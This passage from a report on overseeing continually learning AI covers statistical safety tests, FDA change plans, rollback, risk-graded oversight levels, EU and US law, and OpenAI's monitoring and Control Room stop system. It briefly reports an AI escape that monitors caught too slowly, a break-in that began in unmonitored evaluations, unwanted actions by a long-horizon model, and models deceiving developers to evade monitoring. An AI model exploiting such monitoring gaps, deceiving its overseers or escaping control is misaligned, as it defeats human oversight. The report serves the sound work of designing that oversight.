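2. It uses one part to train and choose a candidate version.
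3. It runs the candidate on the other part, which played no role in that choice.
4. From the results, it calculates an upper limit for g that has at least a 95% chance of being above the true value.
5. If the limit is 0 or lower, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the bank keeps its current version.

Thomas and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as one way to calculate the limit. For an error rate measured on n independent cases, the upper limit is

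observed error rate + √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n).

If the candidate gets 2% of 1,000 cases wrong, the limit is 5.9%, and the algorithm rejects the candidate. With the same error rate on 10,000 cases, the limit is 3.2%, and the candidate passes. The algorithm can therefore reject a safe candidate because there is too little evidence. The limit also depends on the test used. An exact test for yes-or-no outcomes would put it at about 2.9% with only 1,000 cases.

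In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores to predict the university grades of 43,303 students. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within the chosen limit of 0.05 grade points.

Another experiment simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, and it could improve treatment safely with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The simulation does not show how either algorithm would work with real patients.

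The guarantee covers only harms that the user has defined. It also applies to each run separately. If 20 unsafe candidates are each tested with a δ of 5%, the chance that at least one passes could be 64%. A developer who updates often should therefore take each test's δ from the error budget and use new data after a failed test.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a model that someone else's algorithm has already trained. A bank that rents its model could still run a similar test on each new version, but could only accept or reject the version as a whole.

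### The FDA's change plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for some future changes when it first applies to sell the device. Al-Faruque reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026) that the FDA accepted such plans for some time before a 2022 law explicitly authorised them.

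The current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Like the December 2024 version of the same guidance, it recommends three parts. The 2024 text describes them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how often to expect updates. It states whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will receive the same change.
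- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it, install the update and inform users. It sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The protocol includes two of the remedies for bio-creep and repeated testing: the maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, and should keep test data separate from training data. If a version fails for a reason the maker cannot resolve, the maker must record the failure and leave the update out.

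ContaCT, a product that Feng and colleagues discuss, is software that looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. To illustrate where the boundaries lie, the table applies the FDA's 2024 text to changes that ContaCT's maker might want to make.

| Possible change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more scans of the same kind, from the same patient population | Suitable for a plan |
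| Accept scans from another make of scanner | Suitable for a plan |
| Add the patient's age as an input | May be suitable, as a limited new input |
| Let software retrain the model and install the result | The FDA will consider it, and suggests clear limits on what can change |
| Look for a different disease | Outside a plan, because it changes the intended use |
| Retrain as planned but skip an agreed test | Breaks the plan, so probably needs a new submission |

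Changes too minor to need a submission also fall outside the plan, and the maker only has to document them. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally. The FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or a court order.

Makers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a change plan, the law requires the new one to be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A series of small declines after updates therefore does not automatically lower the standard for the next product.

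Change plans are spreading beyond AI and beyond the United States. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. According to Al-Faruque, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has completed a document on how other regulators could adopt such plans. These documents show that regulators find the approach useful, but only patient outcomes could show whether devices updated this way stay safe.

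### What rollback cannot undo

If version 4.3 is faulty, the bank may be able to send new applications to 4.2 within minutes, if it has kept a working copy. A large service can take longer. OpenAI took a day to return to the previous GPT-4o. For an agent, the operator has to restore the weights, memory, tools and instructions together, because the old model may never have been tested with the new memory.

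Rollback does not reverse decisions that have already taken effect. Suppose version 4.3 decided every application for 20 days and wrongly refused 2% of them, affecting 400 people. Going back to version 4.2 helps later applicants but not those 400, some of whom may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. If the log records the version behind each decision, the bank can find the affected cases, score them again and contact the people whose results change. An agent's e-mails or payments may be impossible to recall.

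Copied memories are harder to trace, particularly if a second agent has copied a program that the first one based on a faulty note. Chen and colleagues point out that recovery is harder to prove than an attack. One successful path proves that an attack works, but to prove recovery, investigators must check the places where the bad influence could act again. They must also repeat the tests after the agent resumes learning, because blocking one harmful action does not prove that its cause is gone. These checks are easier if each note and program has a record of what the agent based it on.

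The faulty version also affects the bank's future training data. Because the 400 refused applicants have no repayment records, next year's model may repeat some of 4.3's mistakes. Engineers could leave out data from the 20 days, but they would also lose sound cases, perhaps including early signs of a change in the economy.

### The cost of delay

Every check also delays good updates. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a maker kept retraining a model on a growing amount of data. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a detection rate of about 95%, but some reached it sooner. Averaged over the whole run, the rate was 92% when every update was approved without testing, 82.5% with the error budget, and 57% with no updates. But when new versions got steadily worse, approving every update produced a model no better than guessing.

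The right amount of testing therefore depends on how often updates are bad and how much harm the bad ones do. A simple calculation can help the bank decide how long a trial should last. A trial of T days is worth the delay if

b × c × L × D > (1 − b) × G × T.

Here b is the chance that the update is bad, and c is the chance that the trial reveals it. L is the daily harm from a bad update, D is the number of days it would otherwise run before someone noticed, and G is the daily benefit of a good update.

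Suppose one update in ten is bad, and a trial catches 80% of the bad ones. Suppose also that a bad update causes 20 extra wrong decisions a day for 30 days, while a good one prevents five a day. The trial then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 × 30 = 48 wrong decisions, but each day of delay allows an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 that a good update would have prevented. The trial is therefore worthwhile if it lasts up to about ten days. If the live model is failing and a good update would prevent 25 wrong decisions a day, the limit falls to about two days.

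The calculation is rough, because a longer trial usually catches more faults and the bank can only estimate b from earlier updates. Wrong decisions also differ in severity, so the bank should give more weight to harm it cannot reverse. An urgent repair may justify a shorter trial, but it is rarely a reason to skip saving the old version, because saving it takes little time and keeps rollback possible.

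Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical software, in which an automatic policy approves routine updates and human experts comprehensively review the software every couple of years. That could suit a product with monthly updates. A system that changes every five hours would go through about 3,500 versions in two years, so it would need much more frequent reviews.

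## Matching the strength of oversight to the risk

If the bank gave its post-sorting software the same silent trials, outside testers and daily charts as its credit model, it would spend much of its effort where little can go wrong. An organisation can use six factors to decide how much oversight a system needs: severity, reversibility, the number of people affected, autonomy, the speed and route of learning, and uncertainty about what the system will learn.

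### What should raise the oversight level

Severity is the harm that one wrong decision can do, which can range from a day's delay when a letter is misfiled to a death when a tumour is missed. When one error can be as serious as a missed tumour, people should review decisions before they take effect.

The strength of oversight should also depend on whether an action is reversible. The bank can reverse a refusal after a week, but it can't recall an e-mail, so irreversible actions need a monitor that can block them.

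The number of people affected depends mostly on how many decisions the system makes. A fault that affects 0.5% of decisions harms 50 people a day in a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, and one person every 20 days in a system that makes ten. High-volume systems need automated monitors and comparisons between groups. But a grave harm is inexcusable even at low volume. A system that refuses an applicant because of her sex wrongs her even if its average error rate is low. Punzi and colleagues note that some features of product safety law, which grades risk in advance, are hard to reconcile with protecting fundamental rights.

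Autonomy is how far a system can go before a person has a chance to step in. An income checker that only proposes a figure has little autonomy. It has more if it can change the database, and more still if it can send payments. Systems with more autonomy need tighter limits on the tools they can use and a working stop control.

The speed of learning is how often the system's behaviour changes. How the change is made also matters, because notes in an agent's memory tend to get fewer checks than new weights. An agent with frozen weights and an unchecked memory may therefore need stricter control of its updates than a model that engineers retrain every month.

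Uncertainty about how a system will change is the hardest factor to score. A bank that limits how far a model's weights can move has some idea of what next month's model will be like. It knows much less about how an agent that writes its own tools will change, and it should treat that uncertainty as a reason for more oversight.

Averaging the six scores can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose each factor gets a score from 1 to 5. An AI system that sets drug doses for a few patients might score 5 for severity, 5 for irreversibility, 2 for autonomy and 1 for everything else, an average of 2.5. A shop's self-learning recommendation system might score 1 for severity, 1 for irreversibility, 5 for people affected, 4 for autonomy, 4 for learning and 2 for uncertainty, an average of 2.8. The recommendation system would then get closer oversight than the dosing system. It is safer to base the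 starting level of oversight on the worst plausible harm, then raise it if the system keeps learning.

### Four illustrative levels

Published schemes supply parts of such a scale. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the person's role to the risk, with examples from clinical trials. When the risk is low, an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the difficult ones to a person. When it is medium or high, a researcher takes part in each decision, such as who can join the trial. In the most sensitive cases, people keep final authority, so a researcher approves, changes or rejects the system's safety predictions.

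OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades models by what they can do. A model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

The table combines these ideas with the controls described in earlier sections. It is an illustration and not an official standard.

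| Level | Example | Log and monitor | Human review | Updates | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frozen software that sorts the bank's post | Basic log, monthly error count | Small sample afterwards | Maker tests each new version | Staff can switch it off |
| 2 | The same software, learning from staff corrections | Monitor reads every entry, weekly drift chart | Flagged entries and a random sample | Automatic tests against a fixed reference, saved copies | Staff can restore an earlier version the same day |
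| 3 | Credit model retrained once a year | Full log, separate charts for groups of applicants | Borderline refusals before they take effect, samples of the rest | Independent tester, silent trial, small release | Employee on duty can stop it or roll it back within an hour |
| 4 | Credit model that learns from every loan, or an agent that sends payments and writes its own tools | As level 3, and the monitor can block actions | As level 3, and a person approves actions that nobody can undo | Quarantine until tests and a named person release them | System also stops by itself if the monitor fails |

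Continuous learning raises a system one level here. The post sorter moves from 1 to 2 and the credit model from 3 to 4, so a self-learning post sorter still gets less oversight than a frozen credit model. A frozen system that could kill someone would start at level 4.

A higher level of oversight should involve more than adding people. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that in medical emergencies, human review can cause delays that may do harm. They also cite research on the "moral crumple zone", where clinicians or patients take the blame for failures of a system they could not understand.

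### Why frequent updates need closer oversight

A simple calculation shows how the pace of learning affects risk. Suppose a system makes N decisions a day and receives U updates a year. Each update has a chance q of introducing a fault, a fault harms a share s of decisions, and staff take T days to detect and reverse it. The expected number of harmful decisions in a year is

U × q × N × s × T.

Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of updates are faulty, a fault harms 0.5% of decisions, and staff take ten days to detect it. With one update a year, the expected number of harmed decisions a year is 1 × 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.005 × 10 = 5. With weekly updates, it is 260. If staff detect each fault in one day instead of ten, it falls to 26.

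The harm is spread unevenly over time. One faulty update harms 500 people over ten days, and a system with weekly updates has about a 41% chance of at least one such update in a year. It also has about a 35% chance of going two years without one, so a short clean record is weak evidence that the third year will be clean.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every update has the same 1% chance of a fault, however small the update is.
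- Faults are independent, and each lasts until staff find it, even if another update arrives first.
- Staff can reverse a fault as soon as they detect it.
- The system does not get worse between updates.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about update size. Weekly updates are usually smaller than annual ones, and if each had only 1/52 of the risk, the yearly total would be 5 again. But OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so a developer cannot assume that smaller changes are proportionally safer. A developer can roughly estimate q from past updates. Three faults in 300 updates suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

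An organisation has more control over T. Finding faults in one day instead of ten reduces the expected harm as much as cancelling nine updates out of ten, without delaying good updates.

### How laws and published schemes grade oversight

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by how they are used. Punzi and colleagues describe three groups: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the requirements, and limited-risk systems, which only have to meet transparency requirements. Credit scoring and hiring systems are high-risk whether the model is frozen or keeps learning.

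Article 14 allows finer distinctions within that group. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the deployer to apply. The people who oversee the system must be able to watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The article does not mention learning, although learning could matter as one of the risks.

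Article 14 also contains a fixed rule for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest, so the exemption may apply where an error does the most harm.

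Two other articles directly address learning. Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. A lender that learns only from the applicants it accepted would have to consider how its past refusals affect the next model. The wording may not cover every feedback loop. If a lender charged high interest rates because it predicted defaults, and those rates pushed borrowers of all kinds into default, the predictions would come true without favouring any group. A lawyer could then argue that the outputs were not biased.

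Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that learning after release should not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This approach resembles the FDA's change plan for medical devices. A new operating system could therefore require a new assessment even though months of planned learning might not.

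This gives more protection when the provider describes the planned changes precisely. The provider of a credit model could promise that no weight will move by more than 0.1, but it would be much harder for the provider of an agent that writes its own tools to describe those tools in advance. A description broad enough to cover any tool would not restrict what the agent could create.

The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, the same postponed dates as the logging duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

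Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary with the risk. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, normally allows 15 days but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

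The definitions of a safety incident also differ. The EU's covers harm that has happened. California's also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

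| Scheme | What decides the level | What a higher level changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main duties | The use of the system | Most duties apply only to high-risk uses |
| EU incident reports | The harm that occurred | The deadline falls from 15 days to ten or two |
| California's SB 53 | Whether death or serious injury is imminent | The deadline falls from 15 days to 24 hours |
| OpenAI's framework | What the model can do | Safeguards start during development |
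| Kandikatla and Radeljić | The risk of each use | People take a larger part in decisions |

The EU's risk categories and reporting deadlines do not depend on how fast a system learns. Collecting near-miss reports could fill part of this gap, because a bad update that staff catch in time still reveals a weakness. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries collect these reports systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

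### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's November 2026 account of managing risk describes safeguards that change as a model moves from training to internal use and then to customers. The company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. This fits the case for closer oversight of systems that keep learning.

According to a Chinese-language summary by the technology site IT Home, OpenAI's most advanced models will have no live internet access during training and will run inside restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with system-level protections and real-time monitoring. For release to customers, OpenAI discusses misuse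 and misalignment at scale.

Oversight also increases with capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring and response rules covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and, without waiting for proof, extended the rules to every use of Astra that involved tools.

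In November, OpenAI added a central stop system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an ID from Control Room. Any research job that runs agents must have an approved safety case, a structured argument about its risks.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
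3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and the engine receives a refusal for every later request.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, no research job can get any output from a model. This protects against a monitor that breaks unnoticed, but it also stops harmless work during an outage.

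The 35 seconds start when a monitoring system decides to stop a job, so stopping it faster helps only if the decision also comes quickly, which it did not during the September escape. Control Room stops further output but does not undo earlier actions, so a program that the agent had already started on another machine might keep running.

The safety cases are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. An approved safety case at OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one for an aircraft.

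### Levels that go stale

An organisation sets a level for the system it has assessed, but the system may change later. If the bank grades its income checker as an agent that reads letters and later gives it a payment tool, the old level no longer fits. Article 14 has a similar weakness because the provider chooses the oversight measures before release.

Even a careful assessment can miss what happens in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to keep working on long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

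The usual remedy is to give each level an expiry date and list the events that end it early, such as a new tool, a different group of users, a drift alarm or a serious incident. For a self-learning system, the expiry should depend on the number of updates as well as the date. A yearly review covers one update to a model retrained annually, 52 to a model retrained weekly, and about 1,750 at the pace Cursor reported. Gradual learning may not trigger any of the listed events, so the review should also compare the current system with the version the organisation originally graded.

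### Makers that grade their own systems

A company that benefits from a low risk rating has a reason to understate risk. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

EU law also leaves some of the grading of risk to makers. The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term used in deciding which AI in products counts as high-risk. Under its recitals, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Components meant solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency do not count. This spares harmless features from heavy duties, but it could tempt a maker to describe software that stops a machine near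 a worker's hand as a productivity feature.

One way to strengthen oversight is to bring in outside assessors. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and will publish two reports that list the questions it could not assess.

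OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of access equal to an employee's.

A simpler safeguard is to base oversight levels on facts that an outsider can verify. An auditor can count decisions, list the tools an agent can use, and check whether a person releases each update. A maker has much less room to be optimistic about these facts than about the probability of harm.

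### Frozen systems that age

Heavy control of updates can keep an outdated model in service. The calculation above hid this cost by assuming that the system does not get worse between updates. Suppose instead that conditions change steadily, so that one more decision a day is harmful after 70 days without an update, two more after 140 days, and so on. If each update fully corrects this and updates are evenly spaced, ageing causes

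365² ÷ (2 × 70 × U), or about 952 ÷ U,

harmful decisions a year. The next table adds this to the harm from faulty updates.

| Updates a year | Harm from ageing | Total if detection takes ten days | Total if detection takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 952 | 957 | 952 |
| 12 | 79 | 139 | 85 |
| 52 | 18 | 278 | 44 |

Annual updates are now the worst of the three choices, though they looked safest before. Monthly updates are best if staff take ten days to find a fault, and weekly updates are best if they take one day. Total harm is lowest when ageing and faulty updates cause equal harm, which happens at about 14 updates a year with ten-day detection and about 44 with one-day detection.

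The objection is therefore right about rules that only slow updates down. But oversight that finds faults sooner makes more frequent updates safe enough to be worthwhile. The ageing rate in the example is invented, and annual updates could still be best where conditions hardly change.

### Risks that nobody can estimate

Grading a system by risk requires an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm, and a new system has no track record to base that estimate on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a company that had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in evaluations that the company's misalignment monitors did not cover. If 20% of incidents start in work that a company has graded as safe and left unmonitored, even perfect monitors elsewhere cannot catch more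 than 80% of incidents.

Setting a minimum level of oversight for all systems reduces this problem. Even the lowest level in the illustrative table includes a log and a sample, which give the organisation some chance of discovering that it graded a system wrongly. The organisation can also grade a new system by the worst thing that system could do with its tools and permissions, which requires no estimate of probability.

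Another approach is to start a new system under strong oversight and reduce it as evidence accumulates. This works less well for systems that keep learning. By the rule of three, 3,000 randomly sampled decisions with no harm among them support an upper limit of about 0.1% on a frozen system's rate of harmful decisions. If the system changed every week for a year, only about 58 of those decisions would come from the current version, and those alone would support a limit of only about 5%. Decisions by earlier versions also provide some evidence, but how much depends on how similar the versions are.

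Starting with a high level of oversight delays useful systems, and if every new product begins at the top level, staff may come to treat that level as routine. Setting a fixed date to reconsider the level would limit both problems.

### The burden on small organisations

Much of the cost of oversight does not depend on the number of decisions. If testing, monitoring and review cost $200,000 a year, a lender with a million applications pays 20 cents for each, while one with 10,000 pays $20. The expense matters to large companies too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, and that stricter security has caused significant costs and delays in its research.

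EU lawmakers accept part of this objection. According to the Omnibus's recitals, compliance has been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Omnibus also extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to firms that have just outgrown that category.

Easing requirements for smaller organizations can shift risk to the people their decisions affect, since a wrongful refusal hurts a loan applicant just as much when the lender is small. A small lender can often reduce the cost of oversight without weakening the protection. It could choose a model that its supplier updates once a year, which needs level 3 controls in the illustrative table instead of level 4. Several lenders could share an independent tester, or a supplier could run one monitor for all its customers.

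Relying on a supplier works only if the supplier closes the information gaps that Punzi and colleagues describe. A small lender should therefore ask for notice of every update, the update's test results and access to the previous version, though it may lack the bargaining power to get them.
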